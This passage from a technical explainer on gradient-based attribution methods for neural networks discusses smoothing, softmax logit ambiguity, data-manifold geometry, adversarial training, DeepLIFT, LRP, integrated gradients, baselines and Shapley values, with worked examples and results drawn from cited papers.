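As β grows, SoftPlus bends more sharply at zero, and in the limit it becomes the ReLU. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For each data set, networks were trained from ten random starts. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy (60% for Imagenette, for example) so that the networks being compared were of similar quality.

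They measured a map's complexity by its expected frequency. To compute this, they treated the map as a sum of waves across the image, from broad to fine, and averaged the waves' frequencies, weighted by strength. A speckled map has a high expected frequency. In all four cases, expected frequency rose on average with β, as the theory predicts.

They then compared explanation methods. A smoothing method in effect explains a substitute function, and they define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the substitute. Since the substitute is usually unknown, they estimate the gap by how much the method changes the expected frequency. These are the averages for 1,000 images from Imagenette, in units of 1/10,000:

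| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | SoftPlus (β = 0.9): frequency | SoftPlus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the frequency by about 27% and opens a gap of the same size, which is the trade-off in the paper's title. The raw gradient of the SoftPlus network is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network and has no gap. Smoothing the model before training avoids the need to smooth the explanation afterwards, but the smoother networks reached lower accuracy when Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the accuracy limit and trained for about 200 passes. This is consistent with the fine detail being useful for classification, although they note that ReLU networks also benefit from better-established ways of setting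 the initial weights.

The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. The raw gradient scores zero by definition, so the gap can't show whether the raw gradient matches what the output depends on, which ablation tests try to measure. Two maps can also have the same frequency but highlight completely different pixels. Integrated gradients has a gap of only 0.007 because its maps are about as speckled as raw gradients, so the small gap is little evidence that the two methods agree.

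The size of the effect also depends on the network. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by about 6% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. In one comparison, a vision transformer with ReLUs had slightly smoother gradients than one with GELU, a rounded alternative, contrary to what the theory predicts.

In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues revisit the architectural questions that Balduzzi and colleagues raised, this time with trained networks. Depth made little difference to the amount of fine detail in the maps, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation increased the detail considerably. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave it to future research to reconcile this with the finding that skip connections make gradients less noisy. Both findings could be right, because Balduzzi and colleagues compare gradients at different inputs,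 while Mehrpanah and colleagues look at neighbouring pixels in a single map.

Whether the fine detail is noise depends on the size of the change one wants to explain. If x rises from 0 to 0.001 in the sine example, the output rises by 0.0094. The raw gradient predicts 0.011, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.003 predicts 0.0011. If x rises from 0 to 0.1, the output rises by 0.095, but the raw gradient predicts 1.1 and SmoothGrad predicts 0.111. The raw gradient is therefore needed to find tiny changes that could alter a classification, but it is badly misleading about what x generally does to the output.

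## Can two networks make the same predictions and have different gradients?

Two networks can have different gradients even when their predictions are exactly the same, not just nearly the same as in the sine example. Suppose two networks each take features a and b and assign probabilities to two classes. Network A has logits 2a and 0, and network B has logits 2a + 5b and 5b. At (1, 1), A's logits are 2 and 0 and B's are 7 and 5, but both networks give the first class a probability of 0.88. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2a in both networks, so their probabilities match at every input.

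The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0) in network A and (2, 5) in network B. Reading B's gradient as a list of coefficients would suggest that input b matters more than twice as much as input a, although b never affects any probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this can happen in any classifier that ends in a softmax. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit (5b in the example), every term in the softmax gains the factor e^g(x), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇g(x). Since g could be any function, Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own".

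### Differentiating the prediction instead

The ambiguity disappears if we differentiate something that the probabilities determine. With two classes, the simplest choice is the difference between the logits. In B its gradient is (2, 5) − (0, 5) = (2, 0), the same as in A. With more classes, we can use the logarithm of the probability. If zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability, then

gradient of log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

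Adding ∇g to every logit's gradient adds it once to ∇zₖ and once to the weighted average, because the probabilities sum to 1, so it cancels. Here are the gradients at (1, 1):

| Output | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Difference between logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of the first class | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |
| Probability of the first class | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

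The gradient of a class's log-odds avoids both the ambiguity of softmax logits and the saturation of probabilities, which was the reason for the earlier advice to explain logits. In two-class logistic regression, the single score is already the log-odds, which equals the difference between two softmax logits. A network with many classes also has log-odds for each class.

For a given class and input, the gradients of the probability, log-probability and log-odds are positive multiples of one another, so they rank the features identically. This probably explains why heatmaps based on log-probabilities rarely looked noticeably different from those based on probabilities in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) compared two versions of the VGG-19 image classifier with identical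 probabilities but different logits. Their heatmaps differed greatly when based on logits but were the same when based on probabilities.

A and B are both multinomial logistic regressions, the standard linear model for several classes, so the ambiguity in a network's gradients already exists in linear models. The analogy between gradients and coefficients is exact here, because each logit's gradient is its vector of coefficients. Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by setting one class's coefficients to zero and reading the others relative to that class, which turns B into A. Penalizing the squared coefficients would instead give the logits a and −a, whose squared coefficients sum to 2, compared with 4 for A and 54 for B. The first logit's gradient would then be (1, 0). Each convention gives a unique answer, but both give the same predictions, so we can't use the predictions to choose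 between them.

The same problem arises whenever a final calculation discards part of a network's output. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies networks that predict directions, such as where a person is looking. These networks output the coordinates of a vector, and a fixed formula keeps only its direction. For example, if a network with inputs a and b outputs eᵇ × sin(a) and eᵇ × cos(a), the predicted angle is a, and b affects only the vector's length. At a = b = 0, the sum of the two outputs has gradient (1, 1), but the angle has gradient (1, 0). In artificial images where one half controlled only the length, attributions based on the raw coordinates gave that half up to 72% of the credit. Differentiating the direction instead removes this error.

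### Why do logit gradients look sensible?

If g could be anything, it is surprising that the logit gradients of ordinary classifiers tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on another way to write the logit:

zₖ = log pₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predictions determine the first term but not the second, which contains g. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret exp(zₖ) as proportional to a probability density that describes how common an image is among images of class k. On this view, a logit's gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class, and the gradient looks sensible if the network has implicitly learned what images of that class look like.

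Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with an extra term that pulled the implicit density towards the real distribution of images, and another with a term that pushed it away. They then used each network's gradients to turn random inputs into images with a high logit for a chosen class. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the version whose density was pulled towards the real distribution, and 16% from the version whose density was pushed away.

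This supports their hypothesis, but a simple penalty on the size of the gradient did even better, at 80%, without explicitly modeling the density. Gradients from the network with the better density were also better than the ordinary network's own at identifying pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. A map can therefore be informative because it describes the data well, even if it comes from a different network.

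Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. They also warn that log-probability gradients aren't a complete solution, because a tiny, rapid wave like the one in the sine example can distort them too.

### Directions the data never test

Another ambiguity affects the gradients of probabilities as well as logits. Suppose b always equals a in the data. Then three quite different functions agree on every real input:

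| Function | Gradient | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (3, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2a − b | (2, −1) | 3 | 2.9 |
| 101a − 100b | (101, −100) | 3 | −7 |

This is the problem of correlated features in linear models, and it is much larger in deep networks. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers commonly assume that realistic images lie on or near a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain realistic. Accuracy on real images depends on how the network's output changes along the manifold, but not on how it changes when an image leaves the manifold.

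In the example, the manifold is the line b = a. All three functions increase by 1 when a and b both increase by 1, and the part of each gradient that lies along the line is (0.5, 0.5). The rest of the gradient is perpendicular to the line, and data on the line cannot determine it. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for curved manifolds in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Their result implies that explanations can change while predictions on the data stay fixed.

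Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, identify a different cause of unstable gradients. The inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, two similar inputs with the same output can have gradients in very different directions. For networks with SoftPlus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this change that is proportional to β, which sets how sharply the units bend, so rounder units give a tighter limit. Smoothing can reduce the bending within a network, but it doesn't determine which of several equally accurate networks training will produce.

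To find out how much of a real network's gradient points off the manifold, one has to know where the manifold is. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, solved this by generating their own digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, and used it to turn lists of 10 numbers into images of 32 × 32 pixels. The images therefore lay on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space with 1,024 dimensions. They trained a classifier on the images and divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the length of the whole gradient:

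| Attribution | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.1 |
| Raw gradient | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 |
| Raw gradient, adversarially trained network | 0.68 |

A fraction of 0.31 means roughly 90% of the gradient's squared length is in directions off the manifold, even though the classifier was over 99% accurate. During training, the fraction started at the random level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all had higher fractions than the raw gradient on each of the six data sets tested.

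People also chose the tangent part as the more structured image in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the perpendicular part. But this is weak evidence that the tangent part explains the network. Bordt and colleagues note that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier.

Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the tangent space for nearly half of its inputs and are perpendicular to it for nearly half.

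### Why robust training changes gradients

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network's prediction worse. Adversarial training includes such inputs in the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Researchers have repeatedly observed that the gradients of networks trained this way look cleaner and highlight recognisable parts of objects.

The three functions that agree when b = a suggest why. For any t, the function a + t(a − b) fits those data perfectly. Suppose training also penalises the squared length of the gradient, which limits how much a small change in the input can affect the output. The penalty is 1 for a, 5 for 2a − b, and 20,201 for 101a − 100b. It is smallest, at 0.5, for 0.5a + 0.5b, whose gradient lies entirely along the data. Training can shrink the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data without reducing accuracy, but shrinking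 the part along the data would make the predictions worse.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, apply this reasoning to deep networks. They prove that, for very small random noise, a network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the network is much less sensitive to noise that leaves the manifold than to noise along it. They then train 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 to be increasingly robust and estimate the manifold with an autoencoder.

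Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. With more robust training, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients most closely resembled those of a separate model of the image distribution when the networks were moderately robust. This pattern held for three methods of robust training, which makes the account fairly convincing. But the paper doesn't prove that robust training must have this effect in deep networks, and its measure of a good gradient relies on that separate model.

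Srinivas and colleagues also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero for features unrelated to the class, such as the background in photographs of cats and dogs. This isn't true in general, because the best classifier may need a suppressor, such as the heartbeat channel in the brain-recording example. Robust training may remove the gradient's components in directions where the data don't vary, but there is no reason to expect it to completely remove the gradient for a suppressor.

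The kind of robustness a network is trained for also affects its gradients. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study training in which each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. In a linear model, the largest possible effect of such a change is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks, in the limit of ever more data and units and ever smaller changes. In this limit, a close relative of adversarial training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one with the best balance between a small average sum of absolute gradients and low complexity. Penalising absolute values tends to push many entries to zero, which would explain why these networks have sparse saliency maps.

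Suppose b always equals 2a and the correct output is a. Minimising the squared length of the gradient gives 0.2a + 0.4b, but minimising the sum of absolute values gives 0.5b. Both functions predict perfectly on the data and have small gradients, but a has half the weight of b in the first and no weight in the second. A clean gradient from a robust network therefore depends partly on which input changes its developers chose to defend against.

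Robust training also doesn't solve the softmax problem. Adding g to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, including adversarial examples, so a training loss based on those probabilities doesn't depend on g. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, cites Srinivas and Fleuret's argument as a reason to take gradients from an adversarially trained classifier. Even with such a classifier, it is still necessary to differentiate the prediction instead of a single logit.

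### Is the gradient still true of the network?

Logit gradients are hard to defend on the grounds that they correctly describe one of several functions that fit the data. The gradient (2, 5) is correct for B's first logit, but people who want to explain a classification care about the probabilities, and A and B have the same probabilities everywhere.

The defence is much stronger for the functions a and 101a − 100b, which make different predictions at some inputs. Suppose a and b are readings from two thermometers that have always agreed. If both read 3 and a fault then raises b to 3.1, the output of 101a − 100b falls from 3 to −7, while a stays at 3. An engineer could have foreseen this from the large gradient, but not from accuracy on past data.

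Bordt and colleagues are stricter, saying that an attribution with no meaningful relationship to the data isn't an explanation, even if it is highly relevant to the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) applies a similar standard. It compares two functions that agree on all realistic data, but only one has a non-zero derivative with respect to a certain variable. Since that variable has no direct effect in the process being modelled, the paper counts any credit for it as an error, and the raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all fail by this standard. The standard is reasonable if the goal is to learn about the process, but the non-zero derivative is correct for someone who wants to know how the function would respond to a faulty input.

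Even a correct description of one network may reveal little about the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models, and that another training run could have produced a different model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares how models with equivalent predictions rank their features, and reports substantial disagreement at a rate of 35.4%. That rate depends on the threshold for disagreement, but anyone who uses a gradient to decide which thermometer matters should check whether other equally accurate models agree.

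One could instead report only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. This part is (0.5, 0.5) for a, 2a − b and 101a − 100b, and it correctly shows how each function responds to realistic changes. But it would not show that 101a − 100b fails badly when the thermometers disagree. Ablation doesn't avoid this choice, because removing one of two features that always agree also creates an unrealistic input. At (3, 3), setting b to zero makes the three functions output 3, 6 and 303.

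## Does measuring from a reference input restore what a coefficient gives?

In a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by its feature's difference from a baseline gives that feature's contribution to the change in output. Doing the same with gradients can miss a contribution. For the saturating function f = min(1, 5a) + 0.1b at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives 0 for a and 0.1 for b, even though a adds 1.0 to the output. Several methods are meant to recover the missing 1.0 by measuring how the network's output changes over the whole distance from the baseline to the input.

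### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the baseline and the input. In its basic version, it replaces the slope of each non-linear function with a ratio:

(change in the function's output) / (change in the function's input)

It then multiplies these ratios and the weights backwards through the network, just as backpropagation multiplies slopes. Suppose a network computes f as 1 − ReLU(1 − 5a) + 0.1b. When a rises from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −4 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is −1/−5 = 0.2. The multiplier for a is (−1) × 0.2 × (−5) = 1. If a and b both rise from 0 to 1, a contributes 1 and b contributes 0.1.

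Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Versions of LRP differ in how they divide it, and a simple one does so in proportion to what each input added to the unit's weighted sum. Under that rule, the ReLU in f receives nothing at (1, 1) because it outputs zero there, so a also receives nothing and its credit goes to the constant. Sarpong and Commey list a common version of LRP as equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. LRP therefore doesn't always solve the saturation problem.

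Sundararajan and colleagues describe DeepLIFT and LRP as using "discrete gradients", and object that both can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Here are two such networks:

f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both output zero when x₁ is below 1, and both equal ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) otherwise. At (3, 1) they output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) they output 0. The attributions for (x₁, x₂) are:

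| Network | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| f₂ | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

In f₁, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The output changes half as much as the input, which halves both contributions. In f₂, the −1 is inside a ReLU that only x₁ feeds into, so it reduces only the contribution of x₁. Ordinary gradients don't have this problem, because the chain rule gives the same gradient however we divide the computation into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could arrive at either set of weights for accidental reasons, such as the random starting point.

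### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use only ordinary gradients, but at many points. Let F be the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the usual contribution.

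Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the network's output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (∂F/∂xᵢ at that point)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Therefore

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to approximately the output, so each can again be read as a feature's share. For one molecule that a network classified as active, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

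For f = min(1, 5a) + 0.1b, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The gradient for a is 5 until α reaches 0.2 and zero after that, so its average is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The gradient for b is always 0.1. The attributions are 1.0 and 0.1, which add up to the full change in f of 1.1.

The method also gives credit to redundant features. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), both gradients are 1 until α = 0.5 and zero afterwards, so each feature gets 0.5. In a linear model, a contribution of 0.5 would mean that removing the feature lowers the output by 0.5, but here removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1.

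### Computing the integral

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points, α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. If the steep part of the line is short, a small m can miss it:

| Steps | Attribution for a | Attribution for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| 16 | 0.938 | 0.1 | 1.038 |
| 128 | 0.977 | 0.1 | 1.077 |
| exact | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

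With four steps, the points at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all fall in the flat part, so a gets zero, as it does with the raw gradient. Completeness reveals the error, because the attributions total 0.1 while the actual change is 1.1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this comparison and adding steps if the two numbers differ. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they describe as highly non-linear. The check covers only the total, so it can't detect errors in individual attributions that cancel out.

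The points can be unevenly spaced. *Integrated Decision Gradients* first measures how the output changes along the line and then places more points where it changes fastest. In one example, it placed 31 of 50 points between α = 0 and α = 0.2, where the logit rose from 0 to 7.2.

### Comparisons with raw gradients

In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with gradients at the image in three ways, two of them on the Inception classifier. For one comparison, they took 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the boxes. The boxes covered less than two-thirds of each image, and blacking them out lowered the classifier's score considerably. On 82 of the 100 images, integrated gradients put a larger fraction of the attribution inside the box than raw gradients did. The average difference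 was 8.4 percentage points. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect because a classifier can legitimately use the background. For example, in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

They also took 150 images and blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in each, about a tenth of the image, 100 at a time. On average, the score fell further when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may fall simply because blacked-out images look unnatural and the network wasn't trained on anything like them.

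Both tests compare integrated gradients with plain gradients, which don't include the pixel's value. In the blackout test, blacking out a pixel that is already dark changes little, however large its gradient. Even in a linear model, coefficients alone would do worse on this test than coefficients multiplied by pixel values. Some of the improvement may therefore come from multiplying by the pixel's value instead of from averaging along the line. Comparing integrated gradients with gradient times input would have separated the two effects.

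The third comparison uses the LSTM that predicts "than" after "the shareholders claimed more":

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |
| Gradients | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

The probability of "than" was 0.5307, and the integrated gradients add up to almost exactly that. Their sum is slightly higher, which must be an approximation error, because the probability at the baseline can't be negative. The plain gradients' low total isn't strong evidence against them, since a linear model's coefficients don't add up to its score either. They fail more clearly on "more", which has a slightly negative gradient but gets the largest attribution from integrated gradients.

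In another sentence, the network gave the word "ual" a probability of 0.0062. Integrated gradients attributed 0.0042 of a total of 0.0063 to an earlier "ual", while the gradient was larger for "after" than for "ual". Two sentences are too few to show how often this happens.

### The choice of baseline

Linear contributions depend on a baseline too, but moving the baseline for temperature changes only the contribution of temperature. With integrated gradients, moving one feature's baseline can also change the credit given to other features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. If only the baseline value of x₁ changes, making the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and the credit for x₂ doubles to 1.

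A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Suppose a classifier detects dark objects and its output is 1 − x, where x is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is black (x = 0), the output is 1, and the pixel's attribution is 0 with a black baseline but 1 with a white baseline (x = 1). The raw gradient is −1 in both cases and correctly shows that the output depends on the pixel. Black is the usual baseline for images, so this problem affects every photograph in which something black is evidence for the class.

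Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. They recommend both because a photograph of a microscope can be altered slightly so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the alteration. Black images and images of random noise both qualify, but black may give cleaner maps of edges. For text, they use embeddings of all zeros. No word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

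*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats the baseline as a setting that users have to choose, and notes that its effects had been little studied. One alternative is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. In the dark-pixel example, baselines spread evenly between black and white would give the pixel an average attribution of 0.5 instead of zero, but users would still have to choose the distribution of baselines.

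### The path and interactions

The straight line is also a choice. For x₁x₂, we could raise x₁ from 0 to 1 first, then x₂. While x₂ is zero, raising x₁ has no effect, so x₁ gets a credit of 0 and x₂ gets 1. Raising x₂ first gives the opposite result. Both paths satisfy completeness, as the straight line does, but they divide the credit differently. For a linear function, every path divides the credit the same way.

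Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with two results. The first, taken from research on sharing a project's cost among its participants, is that only path-based methods always satisfy four conditions: completeness, the same attributions for networks that compute the same function, no credit for irrelevant features, and, for a linear combination of networks, the same combination of their attributions. The second is that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

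Averaging over several paths can satisfy all these conditions too. Shapley values, from game theory, do this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output each one causes. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

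This is the same as the raw gradient, so integrating hasn't improved the result for x₂ here. *IG2* describes a similar problem with the maximum of two features, where the smaller one has zero gradient along the whole line, and changes both the path and the baseline to address it.

Integrated gradients can also change abruptly between similar inputs. For the same function, they are (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), while Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) and almost the same at these two inputs. In the unusual case of (1, 1), the line runs along the corner where the function has no gradient, so the attribution depends on the software, and two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions after all. If the software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, a network that computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives (1, 0), and one that computes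 it as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives (0, 1).

The main argument for integrated gradients over Shapley values is that they require less computation. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, and Shapley values require 10,000 runs of the network for each order in which the pixels are changed from the baseline to the photograph. The intermediate inputs also combine pixels from both images, so they may be unlike anything in the training data.

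Neither method can show that two features acted together. Both min(1, x₁ + x₂), where either feature alone is enough, and x₁x₂, where both are necessary, get the attributions (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the 2016 paper, and also say that when features are correlated, attributions, like coefficients, depend on which of them the model happens to use.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

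Averaging along the line is meant to capture the gradients from the steep part, where the output rises, but it gives equal weight to the gradients from the flat part. Those can be large if their components cancel out along the line. Suppose we add 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model. The outputs change by at most 0.01, and on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) they don't change, because x₁ equals x₂ there. But the gradient changes by (10, −10) at every point on that line, so the attribution for x₁ rises by 10 and the one for x₂ falls by 10. Checking completeness can't detect this, because the total stays the same.

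In the three image classifiers that Miglani and colleagues studied, the flat part's contributions had the larger overall magnitude. To see how this affected the finished map, they compared it with maps made from each part alone. A similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical apart from scale. They also measured how well each map ranked the pixels in a removal test, where a larger area is better:

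| Network | Similarity of full map to flat part | Similarity of full map to steep part | Area, full map | Area, steep part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

In all three networks the full map looks more like the flat part, although the flat part accounts for only 10% of the rise in the logit. Leaving it out improved the ranking by about 11–17% and made the attributions somewhat more stable when Miglani and colleagues added slight random noise to the image. The remaining attributions add up to 90% of the change in output, so completeness is mostly preserved.

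*Integrated Decision Gradients* weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point on the line, so completely flat stretches contribute nothing. The paper reports better results than four other methods on three ImageNet classifiers. It also claims the same axiomatic properties as integrated gradients, but the formula as written does not satisfy completeness. For 3a + 0.02b at (1, 200), the output changes at a constant rate of 7 along the line from zero, so the method multiplies the contributions of 3 and 4 by 7 and returns 21 and 28. The ranking is still correct, but the contributions add up to 49 instead of the score of 7. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reduces the noise by adapting the path to each image instead.

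### Are these methods close to gradient times input?

One recent theorem suggests that methods satisfying the usual axioms have less freedom than they appear to. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method with three properties. It is complete for a fixed baseline x′, it gives zero to features that never affect the output, and it is linear in the model, so the attributions for f + λg are those for f plus λ times those for g. They prove that if f is twice continuously differentiable, then for any point x₀

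attribution = (gradient of f at x₀) × (x − x′) + remainder

with the multiplication done feature by feature. The proof starts by writing f as a constant, plus a linear function with the gradient at x₀ as its coefficients, plus whatever is left over. Linearity allows us to explain these parts separately. The constant gets zero because no feature affects it. For the linear part, the axioms force the answer to be coefficient times distance from the baseline. The remainder is the method's attribution for the leftover function. Setting x₀ = x and using a baseline of zero gives gradient times input plus a remainder.

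The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of the remainder. A smooth version of the earlier example, tanh(5a) + 0.1b, meets all the conditions. But at (1, 1), gradient times input is about (0.0009, 0.1) and integrated gradients are about (0.9999, 0.1), so the remainder contains nearly all the credit for a.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of features and M measures how sharply the function curves. This requires all features to lie between 0 and 1 and the method to be Lipschitz continuous in the model, meaning that if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their attributions differ by at most L × ε. Integrated gradients don't meet this condition in general. The wave 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) changed the outputs by at most 0.01 but each attribution by 10, and raising its frequency can make the change in attribution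 as large as we like.

ReLU networks aren't twice differentiable, so the paper covers them by approximating them with smooth functions. As the approximation gets closer to a real ReLU, it curves more sharply at the corner, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, and that the known faults of gradient times input may carry over to every method that satisfies them. They cite Hesse and colleagues to support the claim that integrated gradients behave like gradient times input in deep ReLU networks. This held for networks without biases, but in the ordinary versions the two differed by about 80–98% on average.

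### What attributions can't show about small changes

Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the reference, as the contributions in a linear model do, but they no longer show what happens when a feature changes slightly. For example, the lender's applicant gets an attribution of 1.0 for her income, but more income wouldn't raise her score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and "linear". A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

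A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A outputs x. Model B rises steadily to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Complete attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both models, so the attribution can't show whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior near the input and any number, some model has that behavior and gets that number as its attribution. For any rule based on the attributions, the guaranteed accuracies on models like A and models like B add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

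The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also requires the set of possible models to be rich enough to include functions like B, which can behave in any way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the slope.

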